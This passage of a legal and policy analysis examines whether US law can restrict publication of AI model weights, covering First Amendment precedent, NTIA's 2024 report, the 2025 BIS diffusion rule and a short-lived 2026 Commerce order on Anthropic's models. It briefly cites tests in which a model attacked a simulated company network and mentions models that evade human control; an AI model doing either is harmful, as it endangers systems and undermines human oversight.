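The ruling also has no binding force. Later in 1999, the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000 the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision on whether the newer rules were constitutional.

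### The argument that weights are functional

The main counterargument is that weights are functional and contain almost nothing a person can read. A programmer can learn an idea from source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what the developer meant. On this view, publishing weights is more like distributing a machine than publishing its blueprint. NTIA acknowledged the disagreement by citing law professor Alan Rozenshtein's article *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

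Supporters of the speech claim have a partial answer, because researchers study weights to learn how models work, and they publish weights so that others can check their results. This argument is stronger for a university laboratory than for a company distributing a commercial product.

Even if weights count as speech, courts could still uphold restrictions on publishing them. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that code can be speech, but because code also has a function, they favored a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, the test that laws most often fail. One of them, in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in stating that courts have consistently protected code and that restrictions on publishing it face strict scrutiny.

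Under the more lenient test, the government generally has to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it directly and materially. Whether a restriction would work therefore affects whether it is lawful. A developer could argue that a restriction achieves little if people can download an equally capable Chinese model for free. It could also cite NTIA's 2024 finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. The government could reply with newer evidence, such as the tests in which Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network.

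NTIA noted that a rule based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression. For example, a ban on models that pass a test for building working exploits would be easier to defend than a ban on models that discuss politics.

In October 2026, Vagle wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it was still unclear whether weights are speech, and recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Bernstein ruling suggests that these protections could be clear criteria, a short deadline for officials and quick access to a judge. They would also help developers who care more about predictable decisions than about constitutional theory.

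### What NTIA left undecided

NTIA mentioned the Export Administration Act as one possible authority for the government to restrict weights, with new legislation as the alternative, but wrote that it did "not consider questions of legal authority in detail". Congress had already repealed most of the Export Administration Act in 2018 and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act.

The newer law gives the Commerce Department broad power over sensitive technology. But the department's regulations generally exclude published technology, as Microsoft pointed out in its comment. To control open weights, officials would have to change that exclusion or make an exception to it. The department made such an exception for encryption software in 1996, while Bernstein's case was under way, and the 1999 ruling was about the resulting rules.

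NTIA left several other questions to later analysis, including what the Constitution allows, how intellectual property law applies and how broad any restriction should be. This was reasonable for a report that recommended no restriction. But officials who decided to act on a warning would have to do the legal work first, using up some of the time that monitoring is supposed to provide.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

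The government first tried to control model weights in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that took effect on 13 January 2025. The rule dealt largely with chips, but it also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that this meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement applied worldwide, though ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* lists 17 foreign destinations that would get much more favorable treatment, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

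The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted weights that anyone could download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. It reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models," as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*.

Under the rule, a company would need a license to send its weights privately to a customer in India, but not to publish the same weights for everyone, including people in India. So the rule makes more sense as protection against theft and secret transfers of valuable models than as a way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Developers of the best closed models also had strong commercial reasons not to publish them.

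Even without the exemption, the rule would have missed the best open-weight models of 2026, which fall far below its computing threshold.

The bureau may have relied on NTIA's report, but this is unproven. Both agencies belong to the Commerce Department, and the exemption matches NTIA's advice to leave open weights unrestricted for now. When the bureau introduced the risks of advanced AI, however, it cited a threat assessment from the Director of National Intelligence and a Homeland Security report on weapons, not NTIA. It also said that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, whereas NTIA had said that nobody could yet tell. The bureau could have reached that view from NTIA's report, its own analysis or talks between agencies that left no public record.

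The joint letter had asked for a chance to comment on any export controls for AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments, but only after the rule had formally taken effect. It received 67, about a fifth as many as NTIA had received for its nonbinding inquiry.

Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. No court ruled on the controls on weights, and nobody learned whether they would have worked.

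### The 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further, again with closed models, and ordered Anthropic to get government approval before foreign nationals could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

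The department claimed authority under two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a license for specific exports.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that this was probably not enough. Letting a foreigner see controlled technology can count as an export, but the department had targeted the models themselves without identifying any controlled output. The essay also said it was unlikely that officials could have put the models in a formal export category. The category that would have covered weights was in the abandoned diffusion rule.

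The order took effect on 12 June, and the department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The order therefore left the legal questions unanswered, but it showed how quickly the government can act against a model that runs on its developer's servers.

The same order would have been useless against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Before publication, officials could have argued more simply that an export was about to happen, since putting weights online sends them abroad. But they would also have had to get around the exclusion for published technology and answer the First Amendment objection. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if applied at the right points. For the weights themselves, the only dependable point is before release, when the First Amendment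 objection is also strongest.
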